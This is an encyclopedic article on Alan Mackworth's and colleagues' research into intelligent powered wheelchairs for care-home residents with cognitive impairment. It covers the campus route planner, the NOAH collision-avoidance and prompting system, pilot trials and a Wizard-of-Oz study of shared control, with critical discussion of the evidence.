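# Alan Mackworth's work on intelligent wheelchairs and assistive robots

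## Mackworth and the problem of wheelchairs in care homes

Alan Mackworth (born 1945) is a Canadian computer scientist and professor emeritus at the University of British Columbia (UBC) in Vancouver. From the mid-2000s he worked with colleagues there and in Toronto on powered wheelchairs that older people with dementia could drive without hitting anyone. He already had a long career in artificial intelligence (AI) by then. He was a pioneer of constraint satisfaction, which states a problem as a set of conditions and looks for values that meet them all. In a school timetable, for example, one condition is that no teacher can be in two rooms at once. He also proposed and built the first soccer-playing robots, and RoboCup, the international robot soccer competition, honours him as its "Founding Father". The UBC Laboratory for Computational Intelligence's *Alumni* page lists a 1994 thesis on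 such robots by Michael Sahota, whom Mackworth supervised. He was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) and held a Canada Research Chair in AI from 2001 to 2014. UBC News' profile, *Alan Mackworth*, lists robotics and "technology and aging" among his areas of expertise.

An intelligent wheelchair is a powered wheelchair with sensors and software that can advise the driver or limit, correct or replace the driver's commands. In *Evaluation of an intelligent wheelchair system for older adults with cognitive impairments*, How, Wang and Mihailidis (2013) wrote that few of the intelligent wheelchairs developed over the previous three decades had reached the market, partly because engineers had designed and tested them without the people who would use them. Only some projects had tested their chairs with people who have a cognitive impairment (a loss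 of memory, attention, judgment or orientation, often from dementia), and fewer still with older people who have one.

### The team

Mackworth contributed to the wheelchairs mostly as a supervisor and co-author. Pooja Viswanathan, a doctoral student at UBC, was first author on most of the papers. UBC Computer Science's *CS Theses & Dissertations 2012* lists Mackworth and James Little as joint supervisors of Viswanathan's thesis on NOAH (Navigation and Obstacle Avoidance Help), the team's camera-based wheelchair. Little's field is computer vision.

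Alex Mihailidis, the fourth core member, worked in occupational science and occupational therapy at the University of Toronto, and the collision-avoiding chair owes a good deal to his laboratory. How and colleagues describe successive Toronto prototypes that used a touch-sensitive skirt, an infrared sensor, and then a stereo camera. Viswanathan's early talk at UBC, *An Intelligent Powered Wheelchair to Enable Mobility in Older Adults*, presented preliminary results from tests in the Toronto laboratory.

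Ian Mitchell, William Miller and Rosalie Wang joined later. Mitchell, a UBC computer scientist, had supervised a thesis on reachable sets, the sets of states a moving system can get into, according to UBC Computer Science's *CS Theses & Dissertations 2007*. Miller studied how care-home residents use wheelchairs, and Wang came from occupational therapy and rehabilitation in Toronto. The same list includes Suling Yang's master's thesis on a route planner, the only wheelchair work that Mackworth supervised alone.

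### Why care homes refuse powered wheelchairs

Driving a powered wheelchair takes little strength, but the driver has to control the joystick, notice what is nearby, decide how to respond and remember the destination. According to How and colleagues, many institutions ban powered wheelchairs altogether because some residents may not manage this, and others make residents pass a screening first. A resident who fails the screening and is too weak to push a manual chair cannot get around independently. Caregivers then have to "porter them around", as Viswanathan, Little and colleagues wrote in 2011 in *Navigation and Obstacle Avoidance Help (NOAH) for Older Adults with Cognitive Impairment*.

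This group is probably large. According to How and colleagues, 49% of older adults in Canadian institutions use a wheelchair and about 65% have a cognitive impairment. If the two were independent, about a third of residents would have both, though some of them can still propel a manual chair. The team itself estimated that 60 to 80% of residents have dementia, and in 2007 it cited a 2002 article about depression in a single home for people with memory loss. Because that home admits people for memory loss, its residents can't be used to estimate how common dementia is elsewhere, so the range presumably came from an earlier source. The Canadian figure of 65% falls within that range but covers all cognitive impairment, not just dementia.

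The team also argued that lost mobility does harm in itself. It cited Iezzoni and colleagues (2001), who reported that 31% of American adults with major mobility difficulties were frequently depressed or anxious, against 4% of those without. These adults lived in their own homes, and not all of them were old. *Physical activity, physical mobility, and mental health*, a 2025 Swedish study of people aged 70 and over, also found more self-reported depression among those with impaired mobility. Depression is common in care homes. *Depression in older people living in residential homes* (Dow and colleagues, 2011) gives a range of 4 to 25% for major depression and 29 to 82% for minor depression or depressive symptoms. None of this establishes that a wheelchair would improve anyone's mood, because illness can cause both depression and loss of mobility, and a wheelchair restores only mobility.

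The team worried most about bystanders. Many residents walk with a cane or a walker, and even a minor bump can make them fall. In 2007 the team wrote that a hip fracture usually carries a 40% death rate within six months, citing a 1996 article on Ontario by Jaglal, Sherry and Schatzker. That figure now looks much too high for older people in general. *Attributable Mortality of Hip Fracture in Older Patients*, a 2020 study of 1,010 patients with an average age of 86 at one hospital, found that 14.8% died within six months. *Mortality in older adults following a fragility fracture*, a 2021 study from Ontario, found that one woman in five and one man in three died within a year of breaking a hip.

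Care-home residents do worse, however. The review *Epidemiology of hip fractures* puts excess mortality among German nursing-home residents over the first six months at 57.8% for men and 32.9% for women. So 40% is a reasonable guess for the people a chair in a care home might hit, but not for anyone else. The team had less support for blaming the deaths on complications of the fracture. The same review attributes only 20 to 30% of deaths after a hip fracture to the fracture itself, since most of these patients were already frail.

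Powered wheelchairs and scooters occasionally hit people in care homes. Dickson, Gohil and Unsworth (2023), in *Powered mobility device use in residential aged care*, reviewed the 2018 incident reports of 33 Australian homes with about 2,210 residents. They found 55 incidents involving these devices, 32 of them collisions. Eight incidents involved another person, five of them with physical contact. Nobody died. The two worst injuries, both suspected fractures, happened to residents getting on or off a stationary device. These findings are only partly reassuring, because the homes had already allowed these drivers to use their devices, and most had mild impairment or less. Incidents would very likely increase if residents whom other homes now refuse were also allowed to drive.

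It is also doubtful that screening picks out the right people, because a single test score is a rather poor guide to how someone will behave at a crowded doorway. A common test, the Mini Mental State Examination (MMSE), briefly checks abilities such as orientation, memory and attention, and gives a score out of 30, with lower scores meaning greater impairment. The six residents who tried NOAH scored between 15, which Viswanathan and colleagues class as moderate impairment, and 25, which they class as "mild/intact". Yet the woman who scored 25 was highly disoriented and tended to wander. One 81-year-old in the Australian audit scored 28 on the MMSE, while a different cognitive test rated her impairment as severe.

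Training makes a difference too. *Relationships between Cognitive Functioning and Powered Mobility Device Use*, a 2021 review of 17 studies, concluded that people with varied cognitive impairments can get better at driving with practice. In the Australian homes, 53% of the residents who had incidents had received no training. Lessons from an occupational therapist are therefore a cheaper alternative to an intelligent wheelchair, and a fair test of the wheelchair would compare it with lessons as well as with a ban.

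### What the chair has to do

Six requirements follow from all this.

- Protect the driver. Most of the injuries in the Australian audit were skin tears, from catching a hand, arm or leg on a table, bed, wall or door, or from tipping or falling.
- Protect bystanders, above all those who are unsteady on their feet.
- Restore mobility, which means getting the resident to the dining room and not merely keeping the chair out of trouble on the way. Viswanathan and colleagues rejected chairs that only prevent collisions for this reason: people with cognitive impairment often cannot plan the trip.
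- Respect the driver's preferences about where to go and how. Australian care homes have to accommodate residents' choices as a condition of accreditation, Dickson and colleagues note, including choices that carry some risk.
- Avoid confusing the driver. The team expected that a chair which always moved on its own would confuse and frustrate someone with dementia.
- Reduce caregivers' work. A chair that needs an attendant beside it has saved nobody any time.

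These goals conflict, most plainly when protecting bystanders limits how much mobility a wheelchair can restore. Banning powered wheelchairs would protect bystanders from them completely, but any chair that goes somewhere useful carries some risk, and the designers have to decide how much to accept. The team's early prototypes stopped whenever an object came within 700 mm of the sensor. That margin is sensible around a man with a cane, but it also keeps the driver too far from a dining table to eat. A smaller margin lets the driver reach the table but leaves less room for error around people. Software that could tell tables from people would ease the problem, but it could also mistake one for the other.

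In 2007 the team proposed giving the driver "ultimate high-level control, subject to safety constraints", a form of shared control. The phrase recalls Mackworth's earlier work on constraints. For most of his career he had studied sets of conditions that a system must meet together, some more important than others, and his model of constraint-based agents applies this idea to robots.

### The campus route planner

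Mackworth's most direct contribution to wheelchair users was software for planning routes rather than preventing collisions. Yang (2006), in *The design and implementation of a scheduler and route planner*, observed that satellite navigation works well enough for wheelchair users outdoors but usually doesn't help indoors, where they need to know which door they can get through and where the nearest elevator is. The best route also depends on the person, since a strong young man can take a moderate ramp that an older person would rather avoid. Yang and Mackworth built the software for a tablet computer that the user could mount on the chair, and published two papers on it in 2007.

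The first paper, Yang and Mackworth's *Hierarchical Shortest Pathfinding Applied to Route-Planning for Wheelchair Users*, contains the mathematics. Their map has levels. A campus contains buildings, a building contains floors, and a floor contains rooms. Each link between two places has a weight, such as its length. The program first finds the highest level at which the start and the destination lie in different places, such as two buildings. It then searches for a short path at that level alone, so in this example it ignores everything indoors.

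A short path between buildings may still be a bad route, because the walk inside them could be long. So the program works out two bounds for each coarse path P, where w(P) is the total weight of its links:

maxlength(P) = w(P) + the sum, over the places on P, of the longest distance one might have to cover inside each

minlength(P) = w(P) + the sum, over the places on P, of the shortest distance one might have to cover inside each

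The program can discard a path P only if some other path P′ is certain to be shorter, so that minlength(P) > maxlength(P′). Suppose the direct way between two buildings has 100 metres outdoors and at most 80 metres indoors, for a total of at most 180 metres. A detour past a third building with 200 metres outdoors must be longer, so the program drops it without examining the third building's corridors. It fills in the remaining paths level by level, abandons any that grow past the limit, and returns the shortest. Because it never discards a path that might still be the shortest, the result is the true shortest path, whereas earlier hierarchical methods found a nearly shortest one.

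The hierarchical search is faster on large maps because it skips rooms that do not matter. If every place contains b smaller places and the map has l levels, there are b^l places at the bottom. The time that A*, a standard search method, needs can grow as b^(cl) for some constant c, which is exponential in the number of levels. The hierarchical search needs time proportional to b^c × l if it keeps only one coarse path, and d times that if it keeps d paths. On an artificial map with seven places inside each place and four levels, A* took 8,368 milliseconds and the hierarchical search took 368. With two levels, A* was faster, taking 21 milliseconds against 31, so Yang and Mackworth also wrote a hybrid that switches to A* for the fine detail.

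The working system covered only three buildings at UBC, so the speed probably made little difference. The levels also allowed the screen to show a short path from building to building first, with a "Detail" button that opened the full list of steps. Yang and Mackworth thought that people, "especially the elderly", would prefer the overview to a long string of instructions, and the people who tried their prototypes liked having both.

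The second paper, Yang and Mackworth's *Route Planning and Scheduling for Wheelchair Users*, describes the planner's link to a calendar, Microsoft Outlook. The calendar supplies the destination, so the user does not have to type it in. If an appointment moves, the planner computes a new route. The planner also sends the minimum travel time to the calendar, which can then remind the user early enough to arrive on time. In one of their examples, John, a student with an injured leg, buys textbooks, gets an alert that class starts in ten minutes and looks up the best way there.

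Their other example is Mary, who has used a wheelchair for ten years. When she rejects a route that the planner suggests, the program revises its record of what she can manage. After some months it leaves out the slopes and roads that are too rough for her. Yang and Mackworth present this as a scenario and report no test of the learning itself. A test would have been useful because a refusal is hard to interpret. Mary may have turned down the ramp because it was too steep, because it was raining, or because she wanted to stop for coffee. A driver with dementia may also have forgotten where the trip was going, and a program that treated that refusal as information about ramps would learn the wrong thing.

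Their small user study did not address this problem. Two wheelchair users and two non-users each spent about half an hour pretending to be computer science students at UBC, while the researchers recorded correct and incorrect clicks, questions and time. The tasks required participants to read a screen, use a menu and judge a proposed route. Care-home residents with dementia often cannot do these things. In 2007 the team set out to combine the planner with the collision-avoiding chair, so that the chair would learn a resident's likely destinations from a daily schedule a caregiver entered.

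## How the wheelchair detects obstacles and guides its driver, and how it was tested

*An Intelligent Powered Wheelchair to Enable Mobility of Cognitively Impaired Older Adults* (Mihailidis, Elinas and colleagues, 2007) described the infrared and stereo-camera prototypes from Toronto, which stop the chair before a collision and give the driver directions around the obstacle. Mackworth was not an author, but in the same year he and his UBC colleagues used the prototypes as the starting point for their own chair.

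### From camera image to stop command

An infrared sensor of this kind sends out light and measures what comes back. Daylight also contains infrared, which can drown the signal. A stereo camera sends out nothing. It has two lenses side by side, and software matches each point in the left image with the same point in the right one. The closer the point, the more it shifts between the two images:

Z = f × B / d

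Here Z is the distance to the point, f the focal length, B the gap between the lenses and d the shift, called the disparity. In natural light the camera outperformed the infrared sensor, so the team preferred it for ordinary rooms.

The result is a depth image, which gives a distance for each point in view. The software, as How and colleagues explain, keeps only the nearest point in each column of the image and plots it on an overhead map of the floor called an occupancy grid. Each cell is marked occupied, free or unknown. This method works for obstacles at many heights, such as the edge of a table, which a laser scanning at one level can miss. When an obstacle inside the 700 mm limit stopped the chair, a spoken prompt directed the driver towards the side with more free space.

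In 2007 the team reported that the camera prototype detected imminent collisions with 96% accuracy, always gave the right direction and never raised a false alarm. According to How and colleagues, the 96% comes from tests in which researchers drove the chair 20 times each at a wall, a walker, a cane, a standing person and a person who stepped into its path. The chair failed to stop twice for the wall and twice for the cane. In another 20 runs with nothing in the way, it never stopped without cause.

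These results are good for a prototype but are weak evidence that the chair is safe. A chair that misses 4% of obstacles would hit two of every fifty that its driver steered straight at. The chair gave no false alarms in twenty runs, but its true rate of false alarms could still be as high as 14%. Its failures to detect the cane matter less, because someone is holding a cane when it is in use, and the chair stopped for people every time.

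The chair moved at only 0.16 m/s, about an eighth of walking pace. The prototype updated its picture of the surroundings 2.25 times a second, so the chair travelled 7 cm between updates. At a walking pace of 1.2 m/s, it would travel 53 cm between updates, using up most of the 70 cm margin before the software detects an obstacle.

The team wrote that residents this frail needed a system as close to 100% accurate as possible, and it planned to add a bumper skirt to stop the chair on contact. Toronto researchers tried such a skirt with six nursing-home residents who had mild dementia. According to How and colleagues, it stopped the chair before any serious collision, but gaps in the skirt, bumps in the floor and objects above it caused missed or false detections. Combining the skirt with the camera made sense because a skirt can detect a wall that the camera misses. However, the chair that Viswanathan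 and colleagues describe in 2011 has a camera and a laptop but no skirt.

### NOAH's three modules

*NOAH for wheelchair users with cognitive impairment* (Viswanathan, Mackworth and colleagues, 2008) proposed a chair that would also give its driver reminders and directions. By 2011 NOAH consisted of three programs running together on the laptop.

The Collision Detector developed from the 2007 prototype and runs all the time. When an obstacle comes too close, the detector stops the chair and blocks movement towards the obstacle, but the driver can still move in other directions. An earlier version also told the driver which way to turn, but the team switched those prompts off for the pilot, so the only spoken directions were about the route.

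The Route Planner needs a map of the building, which the team made by sending a small robot with a laser scanner around the test area. Viswanathan and colleagues had chosen a camera for the wheelchair partly because lasers are expensive and use a lot of power, but the robot would still have to map each care home once. A person then marks the start and the destination on the map, and the program computes the best route between them. Viswanathan explains in *Evaluation of the Navigation and Obstacle Avoidance Help (NOAH) system* that the program works out the chair's position during the drive from landmarks in the camera images. It uses this position to determine whether the driver is on the route, off it or stopped, and whether a turn is coming up. It also uses the Collision Detector's data to avoid sending the driver towards an obstacle.

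Yang and Mackworth's campus planner gave its user a list of steps to read. NOAH speaks one direction at a time, and its Prompter determines when. Too many prompts would irritate a driver who knows the way, but a confused driver would be stranded without enough of them. The timing is difficult because no sensor measures confusion, and a driver who stops may have forgotten the destination or may be looking out of the window.

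The Prompter therefore uses a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a method for choosing actions when the true state can only be estimated. A POMDP lists the possible states, actions and observations. It gives the probability that each action leads from one state to another, the probability of each observation in each state, and a reward or cost for what happens. The program never knows the state, so it keeps a belief b(s), which is the probability of each state s. After taking action a and receiving observation o, it updates the belief:

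b′(s′) ∝ P(o | s′, a) × Σ P(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sum is over all the earlier states s. The program then takes the action with the highest expected total reward, counting later steps as well as the next one.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose that a driver who is aware of the route stops for no good reason in 10% of time steps, and a driver who has lost track does so in 60%. The program starts with an 80% probability that a woman is aware of the route. If she stops, the weights are 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for being aware and 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 for having lost track, so the probability that she is aware drops to 40%. If she is still stopped at the next step, and her state of mind has not changed, it drops to 10%. With a small penalty for needless prompts, the program might give no prompt after the first step and tell her to move forward after the second.

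The wheelchair's model tracks whether the driver is aware and whether they respond to prompts. It can do nothing, give a prompt or call a caregiver. The researchers set the probabilities from their knowledge of the intended drivers instead of estimating them from recorded drives. COACH, an earlier system, uses a similar model to prompt people with dementia through washing their hands.

One of the residents in the pilot, a 91-year-old woman, missed a turn in both her first and last runs with NOAH because a prompt came late. The Collision Detector could not have prevented this, since it blocks only movement towards an object and a wrong turn can be free of obstacles. The Route Planner checks the chair's position at fixed intervals, so it can detect that she is off the route only at the next check. The Prompter's model then raises the probability that she needs help, and the Prompter can give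 instructions such as "off route – turn around". NOAH redirected her, and she reached the destination. The two mistakes together added about five metres to the distance she travelled.

### The 2011 pilot

Viswanathan and colleagues tested NOAH in a care home with six residents, two men and four women aged 66 to 97. Each resident drove eight runs with the system and eight without. Three residents, chosen at random, drove the runs without it first, and the other three drove the runs with it first. The course was a maze of Styrofoam boards with left and right turns, a narrow straight stretch, obstacles to weave around and a stop sign at the end. The chair's top speed was 0.25 m/s and the shortest route measured 11.31 metres, so a run took at least 45 seconds.

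Before each set of runs, the researchers taught the resident to drive and then took them along the correct route in their manual wheelchair. To limit learning, they alternated between two obstacle layouts and varied the chair's starting direction. They also had to adjust the test for individual residents. The 97-year-old had a severe visual impairment and could not understand some of the prompts, so the team simplified the recordings and added one of her native languages. The 80-year-old mixed up left and right and drove with markers on her hands. The 91-year-old always started facing the entrance, because any other direction made her more anxious.

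| Resident's age | Began | Frontal collisions per run, without NOAH | Frontal collisions per run, with NOAH | Mean route without NOAH (m) | Mean route with NOAH (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97 | without | 8.00 | 1.38 | 18.21 | 11.31 |
| 71 | without | 1.13 | 0 | 11.31 | 11.31 |
| 66 | with | 0.13 | 0 | 13.92 | 11.31 |
| 86 | with | 0.25 | 0.13 | 11.68 | 11.31 |
| 91 | without | 0.50 | 0.13 | 18.91 | 11.94 |
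| 80 | with | 3.13 | 0.25 | 11.31 | 11.31 |

Across all six residents, frontal collisions fell by 86%, from 105 in 48 runs to 15, or from about 2.2 per run to 0.3. But the 97-year-old and the 80-year-old had 89 of the 105 baseline collisions, so the pooled figure mostly reflects those two women. The other four residents went from 16 collisions to 2. For the 66-year-old and the 86-year-old, the difference was one collision each in eight runs, which could easily be luck.

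The 80-year-old's results are the best evidence that NOAH works. She drove with it first and had 2 collisions, then drove without it and had 25, even though she had more practice by then. Practice could explain part of the improvement in the residents who began without NOAH. It very likely did for the 71-year-old, the only resident whose collisions showed a learning effect.

NOAH's directions helped a different group, the three residents with short-term memory deficits, aged 97, 91 and 66, who took much longer routes without them. The 71-year-old and the 80-year-old took the shortest route in every run but hit more things than anyone except the 97-year-old. The 91-year-old steered well, but she asked "Where am I going?" when she drove without prompts. With them, she described the task as trying to get from one room to another. She would have gained little from a chair that only prevented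 collisions, while the 80-year-old needed that help more than directions. Viswanathan and colleagues suggested that a later version of the Prompter should model memory and spatial awareness separately.

It is hard to say how much of this would carry over to an ordinary corridor. The team used foam obstacles for safety, but residents may have steered less carefully because hitting foam does no harm. That would have increased the number of collisions without NOAH and made the improvement look larger than it would be among real furniture. The obstacles also stood still, so the pilot did not test the situation that had worried the team most, an unsteady resident walking past.

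The collision figures also cover only frontal collisions, although the researchers taught residents to get out of a blocked position by reversing first. NOAH's camera faces forward, so it could not detect obstacles behind the chair. A researcher followed close behind throughout, ready to help a confused driver or stop the chair, so the pilot does not show what would happen to a resident driving alone. The researchers timed every run but left the times out of the 2011 paper. They did mention that the stops confused some drivers and lengthened some runs.

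The pilot hardly tested the call to a caregiver. The researchers wanted residents to follow the prompts, so they penalized the call heavily in the POMDP, and the Prompter would almost never choose it. The call would matter a great deal in a care home because it is the only thing NOAH can do for someone who is wandering and does not respond to prompts. If NOAH called too often, however, caregivers would be back to escorting residents around.

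### When the directions were wrong

Most of the wrong prompts came near the end of a run, because small errors in the estimated position had added up by then. The maze was only 11 metres long. A trip from a bedroom to the dining room could be several times that, and the directions would get worse along the way unless the chair corrected its position estimate. Viswanathan and colleagues proposed resetting the estimate at known landmarks or adding sensors to the wheels.

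Some residents coped well with the errors. The 66-year-old ignored wrong prompts when he was confident of the direction. The 97-year-old refused a prompt to drive towards an obstacle hidden from the camera, saying "no sense!"

Viswanathan (2012), in *Navigation and Obstacle Avoidance Help (NOAH) for elderly wheelchair users*, found that all the residents usually followed correct prompts but differed markedly in how often they followed incorrect ones. Those who were unsure of the way relied on the prompts more, which is why the prompts shortened their routes. It also means that the people who benefit most from NOAH are the least able to catch its mistakes. The average accuracy of the prompts doesn't reflect this, since a wrong direction that a confident driver would ignore may send a confused one down the wrong corridor.

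### Later trials

In 2013, How and colleagues published a separate evaluation, done in Toronto without Mackworth. Their improved camera system updated about 24 times a second, ten times as often as the 2007 prototype. They repeated the earlier test at 0.16 m/s under fluorescent light, and this time the chair stopped in all 100 approaches.

Five residents then enrolled to test the wheelchair, and two of them, aged 62 and 69, finished, each making five runs with the system and five without. Both had fewer collisions with it. The 69-year-old's share of right turns completed without a collision rose from 10% to 100% with the system. Collisions still happened, even within the camera's field of view, because drivers turn, which the researchers had not done in the first test. The camera had a blind spot closer than about 500 mm, so a driver who stopped 700 mm from an obstacle and then turned could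 bring it into the blind spot and hit it. The camera also did not cover the sides or back of the chair. How and colleagues expected the system to work well in hallways and large rooms and badly in crowds.

The spoken directions helped less than the researchers had hoped. The two residents followed 76.5% and 56.4% of the correct prompts, and neither finished the course faster with the system. Both drove without it first, because nobody assigned to the opposite order completed the study, so practice could account for some of their improvement. NOAH's pilot largely avoided this problem by balancing the order.

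A larger trial in Rennes, France, *SWADAPT1* (Leblong, Fraudet and colleagues, 2021), tested collision avoidance on experienced drivers. It enrolled 25 regular users of powered wheelchairs, and the 23 who completed it had a mean age of 48 and no cognitive disorders. The researchers' module has distance sensors on all sides and gradually alters the chair's path around an obstacle, stopping only when the chair meets one head-on. On the hardest of three courses, the mean number of collisions per driver fell from 2.0 without the module to 0.65 with it (p = 0.028), though 5 drivers had more collisions with the module, while 11 had fewer. The two easier courses showed no significant difference, since these drivers rarely hit anything there. Leblong and colleagues conclude in their abstract that the module does not reduce speed, but their timings show that drivers took about 3% longer with it on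 the hardest course.

The effect was bigger among people who had difficulty driving. When the Rennes group tested the module on 18 such people, mean collisions on the hardest course fell from 7.3 to 1.33, a reduction of 82%. This is close to the 86% reduction in NOAH's pilot and makes that result more believable, though the French chair had better sensors and avoided obstacles differently. Pôle Saint Hélier's *Evaluation of a Robotic Assistance Module Against Positive and Negative Obstacles* registers a third trial, now complete, of a version that also detects drop-offs such as kerbs. The trial enrolled 18 people with neurological disorders and excluded anyone who could not understand the procedure, which would rule out many care-home residents.

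By 2026 such systems were on sale. Loke, Goh and colleagues, in *A Minimal, Deterministic Approach to Shared Control for Safe Powered Wheelchair Driving*, count two commercial products that assist wheelchair drivers without changes to the building. They tested one of them, LUCI, which slows the chair near obstacles and drop-offs, in a busy hospital. One of the researchers works for LUCI's manufacturer. The four participants, aged 29 to 65, had conditions such as spinal cord injury and cerebral palsy, and three completed the driving sessions. Those three had 52 safety incidents without assistance and 16 with LUCI.

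Loke and colleagues also tried REACT, a program that turns the chair towards a clearer path when LUCI would otherwise slow it sharply. With both running, the total number of incidents fell to 12, but adding REACT did not help every driver. A 64-year-old man who steered by sipping and puffing on a tube went from 9 incidents with LUCI alone to 3 with both. A 29-year-old man with impaired vision had 33 incidents without assistance, 4 with LUCI alone and 7 with both.

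## How much control the driver should keep

A wheelchair that detects an obstacle can stop and let the driver find a way round, steer round the obstacle itself, or drive the whole trip. The more it does, the less the driver decides. The team's 2007 rule gives the driver high-level control, which covers where to go, within safety constraints. Under this rule, a resident may choose the lounge over the dining room but may not drive into a man with a cane. The team also wanted the chair to have some low-level autonomy, to get through tight spaces or make up for an unsteady hand, and planned to tune the balance to each driver's impairments and the situation. The rule narrows the choice only a little, because it doesn't settle whether the chair should steer the resident round the man or just stop, or what it should do if she has forgotten where she was going.

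### Switched and shared control

*Shared Control Policies for Safe Wheelchair Navigation of Elderly Adults* (Mitchell, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes three ways to divide control between the driver and the computer. In switched control, they take turns. In shared control, the computer combines the driver's commands with its own as the chair moves. In supervisory control, the driver gives an occasional instruction, such as a destination, and the computer does the rest. *Intelligent wheelchair control strategies for older adults with cognitive impairment* (Viswanathan, Zambalde and colleagues, 2016) classifies NOAH as switched control because either the driver or the system has full control at any moment.

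The simplest kind of shared control is a weighted average:

motor command = w × driver's command + (1 − w) × computer's command

Here w is a number between 0 and 1. When w is 0.5, the driver's command to go straight ahead and the computer's command to go 40° to the right at the same speed combine to send the chair 20° to the right. Some designs change the weights during the drive. One chair that Viswanathan and colleagues describe sets them based on how safely, smoothly and directly the driver has been driving.

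If the driver steers left of a pillar and the computer steers right of it, averaging their commands can send the chair straight into the pillar. Loke and colleagues note that blending commands can also make a chair deadlock or behave unpredictably when the computer is unsure what the driver intends.

### What drivers said about the stops

Some residents in Viswanathan and colleagues' 2011 pilot found NOAH's stops frustrating. The 66-year-old man complained during a run that "it's not going where I'm telling it to go". The 86-year-old woman called the chair "responsive" without NOAH and "regulated" with it, but she appreciated hearing why it had stopped. Both rarely hit anything without NOAH, so they had little to gain from its stops.

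The residents judged their own needs fairly well. Five of the six could say whether they needed collision avoidance. The three with the fewest collisions thought they did not, and the other two wanted it. This is a small point in favour of asking drivers how much help they want.

The participants disagreed about whether they wanted a chair that drives itself. Three would use one if it worked properly. The 66-year-old was open to the idea but preferred to drive himself and get help only when he needed it. The 91-year-old, who tended to forget where she was going, said "I want to be in control!" Of those who answered, the two with the most trouble remembering the route also wanted the most control. Mitchell and colleagues call this result counter-intuitive, but add a question mark. It may make sense, because someone who can't remember where a chair is taking her has good reason to dislike one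 that sets off by itself.

*Intelligent Wheelchairs for Cognitively-Impaired Older Adults in Long-Term Care* (Viswanathan, Little and colleagues, 2013) reviewed the few studies with this group. The findings included frustration with the wheelchair's stopping and a wish for autonomy. But nobody had yet let residents compare different kinds of help.

### The Wizard-of-Oz study

The team, which included Mackworth, wanted residents' views on the three kinds of chair before building them, while the designs were easier to change. They ran a Wizard-of-Oz study, in which a person does what the finished machine would do. An operator stood somewhere inconspicuous with a wireless PlayStation 3 controller that could override the driver's joystick. Interviews alone had not worked well, and Mitchell and colleagues noted that residents, and even interviewers, lacked a shared vocabulary for the technology.

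Ten residents of three care homes in the Vancouver area took part, six women and four men aged 62 to 98, all with mild to moderate cognitive impairment. Three already drove powered wheelchairs. Five of the other seven had tried to get one and failed because they could not drive safely. On five separate days each resident did one of five tasks:

- getting in and out of an elevator
- docking under a table
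- backing into a space between two chairs
- driving along a hallway and back around unexpected obstacles
- steering through an obstacle course

Each participant did each task three times in each of three modes, for a total of 45 runs. The researchers randomized the order of the tasks and modes.

The first mode, basic safety, limited only the speed. The chair started at 0.3 m/s, so an obstacle 0.6 m away was two seconds off. From that point the chair slowed down to keep the driver at least two seconds from a collision, which means

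speed towards the obstacle ≤ distance ÷ 2 seconds

At 0.45 m, for example, the speed limit was 0.225 m/s. At 0.3 m the chair stopped, and the driver could only move away. But when the task was to park at something, the driver could still creep towards it after the stop. This exception lets the driver reach a dining table, but it only works if the destination has been specified. In the study, the researcher announced each destination. In everyday use, the driver or a therapist would have to provide it.

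In the second mode, steering correction, the chair turned away from anything within 0.3 m without slowing down. It used the speed limits only for parking, when there was no free space ahead, or when the driver left the test area. It also gave turning directions to drivers who were off the route. The team counts this mode as shared control, but according to Mitchell and colleagues the operator took over completely at about 0.3 m and kept control until the obstacle was roughly 0.6 m away. That is closer to switched control by their own definitions. It may explain why two residents noticed jerks when they and the operator wanted different things, and why Mitchell and colleagues found it hard to return control to the driver.

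In the third mode, automatic, the chair did the whole task. The driver could stop it by pulling back on the joystick or telling the researcher.

### Which mode the residents preferred

After each task, the residents ranked the three modes. Each cell below shows how many preferred each mode in a pair. The others had no clear preference.

| Task | Steering correction vs basic safety | Steering correction vs automatic | Automatic vs basic safety |
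|---|---|---|---|
| Elevator | 7 to 1 | 5 to 4 | 5 to 4 |
| Docking under a table | 4 to 3 | 5 to 3 | 4 to 4 |
| Backing into a space | 5 to 1 | 6 to 3 | 6 to 3 |
| Hallway | 5 to 1 | 2 to 5 | 5 to 3 |
| Obstacle course | 7 to 3 | 8 to 2 | 6 to 4 |
| All 50 rankings | 28 to 9 | 26 to 17 | 26 to 18 |

Viswanathan and colleagues estimated that the odds of choosing steering correction were 2.14 times those of choosing basic safety (95% confidence interval 1.31 to 3.52) and 1.79 times those of choosing automatic (1.09 to 2.93). Both differences are statistically significant. The first ratio is lower than 28 to 9 because the analysis counts the 13 undecided rankings as evidence of no difference. The odds of choosing automatic were 1.20 times those of choosing basic safety (0.72 to 1.98), which could easily be chance. No difference was significant within any single task. The 50 rankings came from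 only ten residents, so one resident with a firm opinion counts five times.

Viswanathan and colleagues suggest that residents will give up the steering for a moment if the chair keeps moving. Basic safety never turned the chair by itself, so it left the driver the most control over direction, yet it came last of the three modes. One man complained that it "stopped a lot", and it left him to find the free space by trial and error. Somebody also has to get a stopped chair going again, and residents needed more help from the researchers in this mode than in the other two.

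The task also mattered. Automatic came first only in the hallway, which residents must use to get anywhere and which fills up at mealtimes. Residents also rated the hallway as less physically demanding with automatic or steering correction than with basic safety. At the table, automatic did no better than basic safety. Residents waved, shouted "stop!" or reached out to tap the tabletop as the chair carried their knees towards it, although it was moving slowly.

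Preferences also changed with how people felt. A man with Parkinson's disease wanted the automatic mode to take him to the dining room when he could hardly move, but "in other times, I want to do it myself". One woman would use the automatic mode when she was tired or sore, and another would use it "all the time, all day long" because she was lazy. A setting chosen when a resident gets the chair would therefore often be wrong, since the amount of control that person wants can change even within a day.

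Practice seems to have led some residents to prefer driving themselves. One woman who thought she was a bad driver preferred the automatic mode after her first session, but later preferred the other two modes and said the safety features had made her "a better driver". The man with Parkinson's deliberately drove at obstacles and passing staff to see whether steering correction would work, and trusted it more afterwards. "No preference" answers were also most common on the first day. However, the study can't separate the effects of practice from those of the tasks, because residents did a different task each day and the team did not balance the task order.

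### How far to trust the rankings

The operator drove the automatic mode almost perfectly. He also detected the obstacles in the other modes, so none of them had NOAH's blind spots or late prompts. Residents therefore chose between three modes that worked better than they would have on a real chair. This probably favoured the automatic mode most, because it depends most on the machine, and residents might have ranked a real self-driving chair last.

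The team told participants about the operator before every session, but some participants' comments suggested that they thought the chair was acting on its own. This helps in one way, since the study was meant to find out how people react to a machine. But if some residents remembered the operator and others forgot, they were rating different things. Two researchers also stayed nearby, which may have made participants feel safer than they would have alone.

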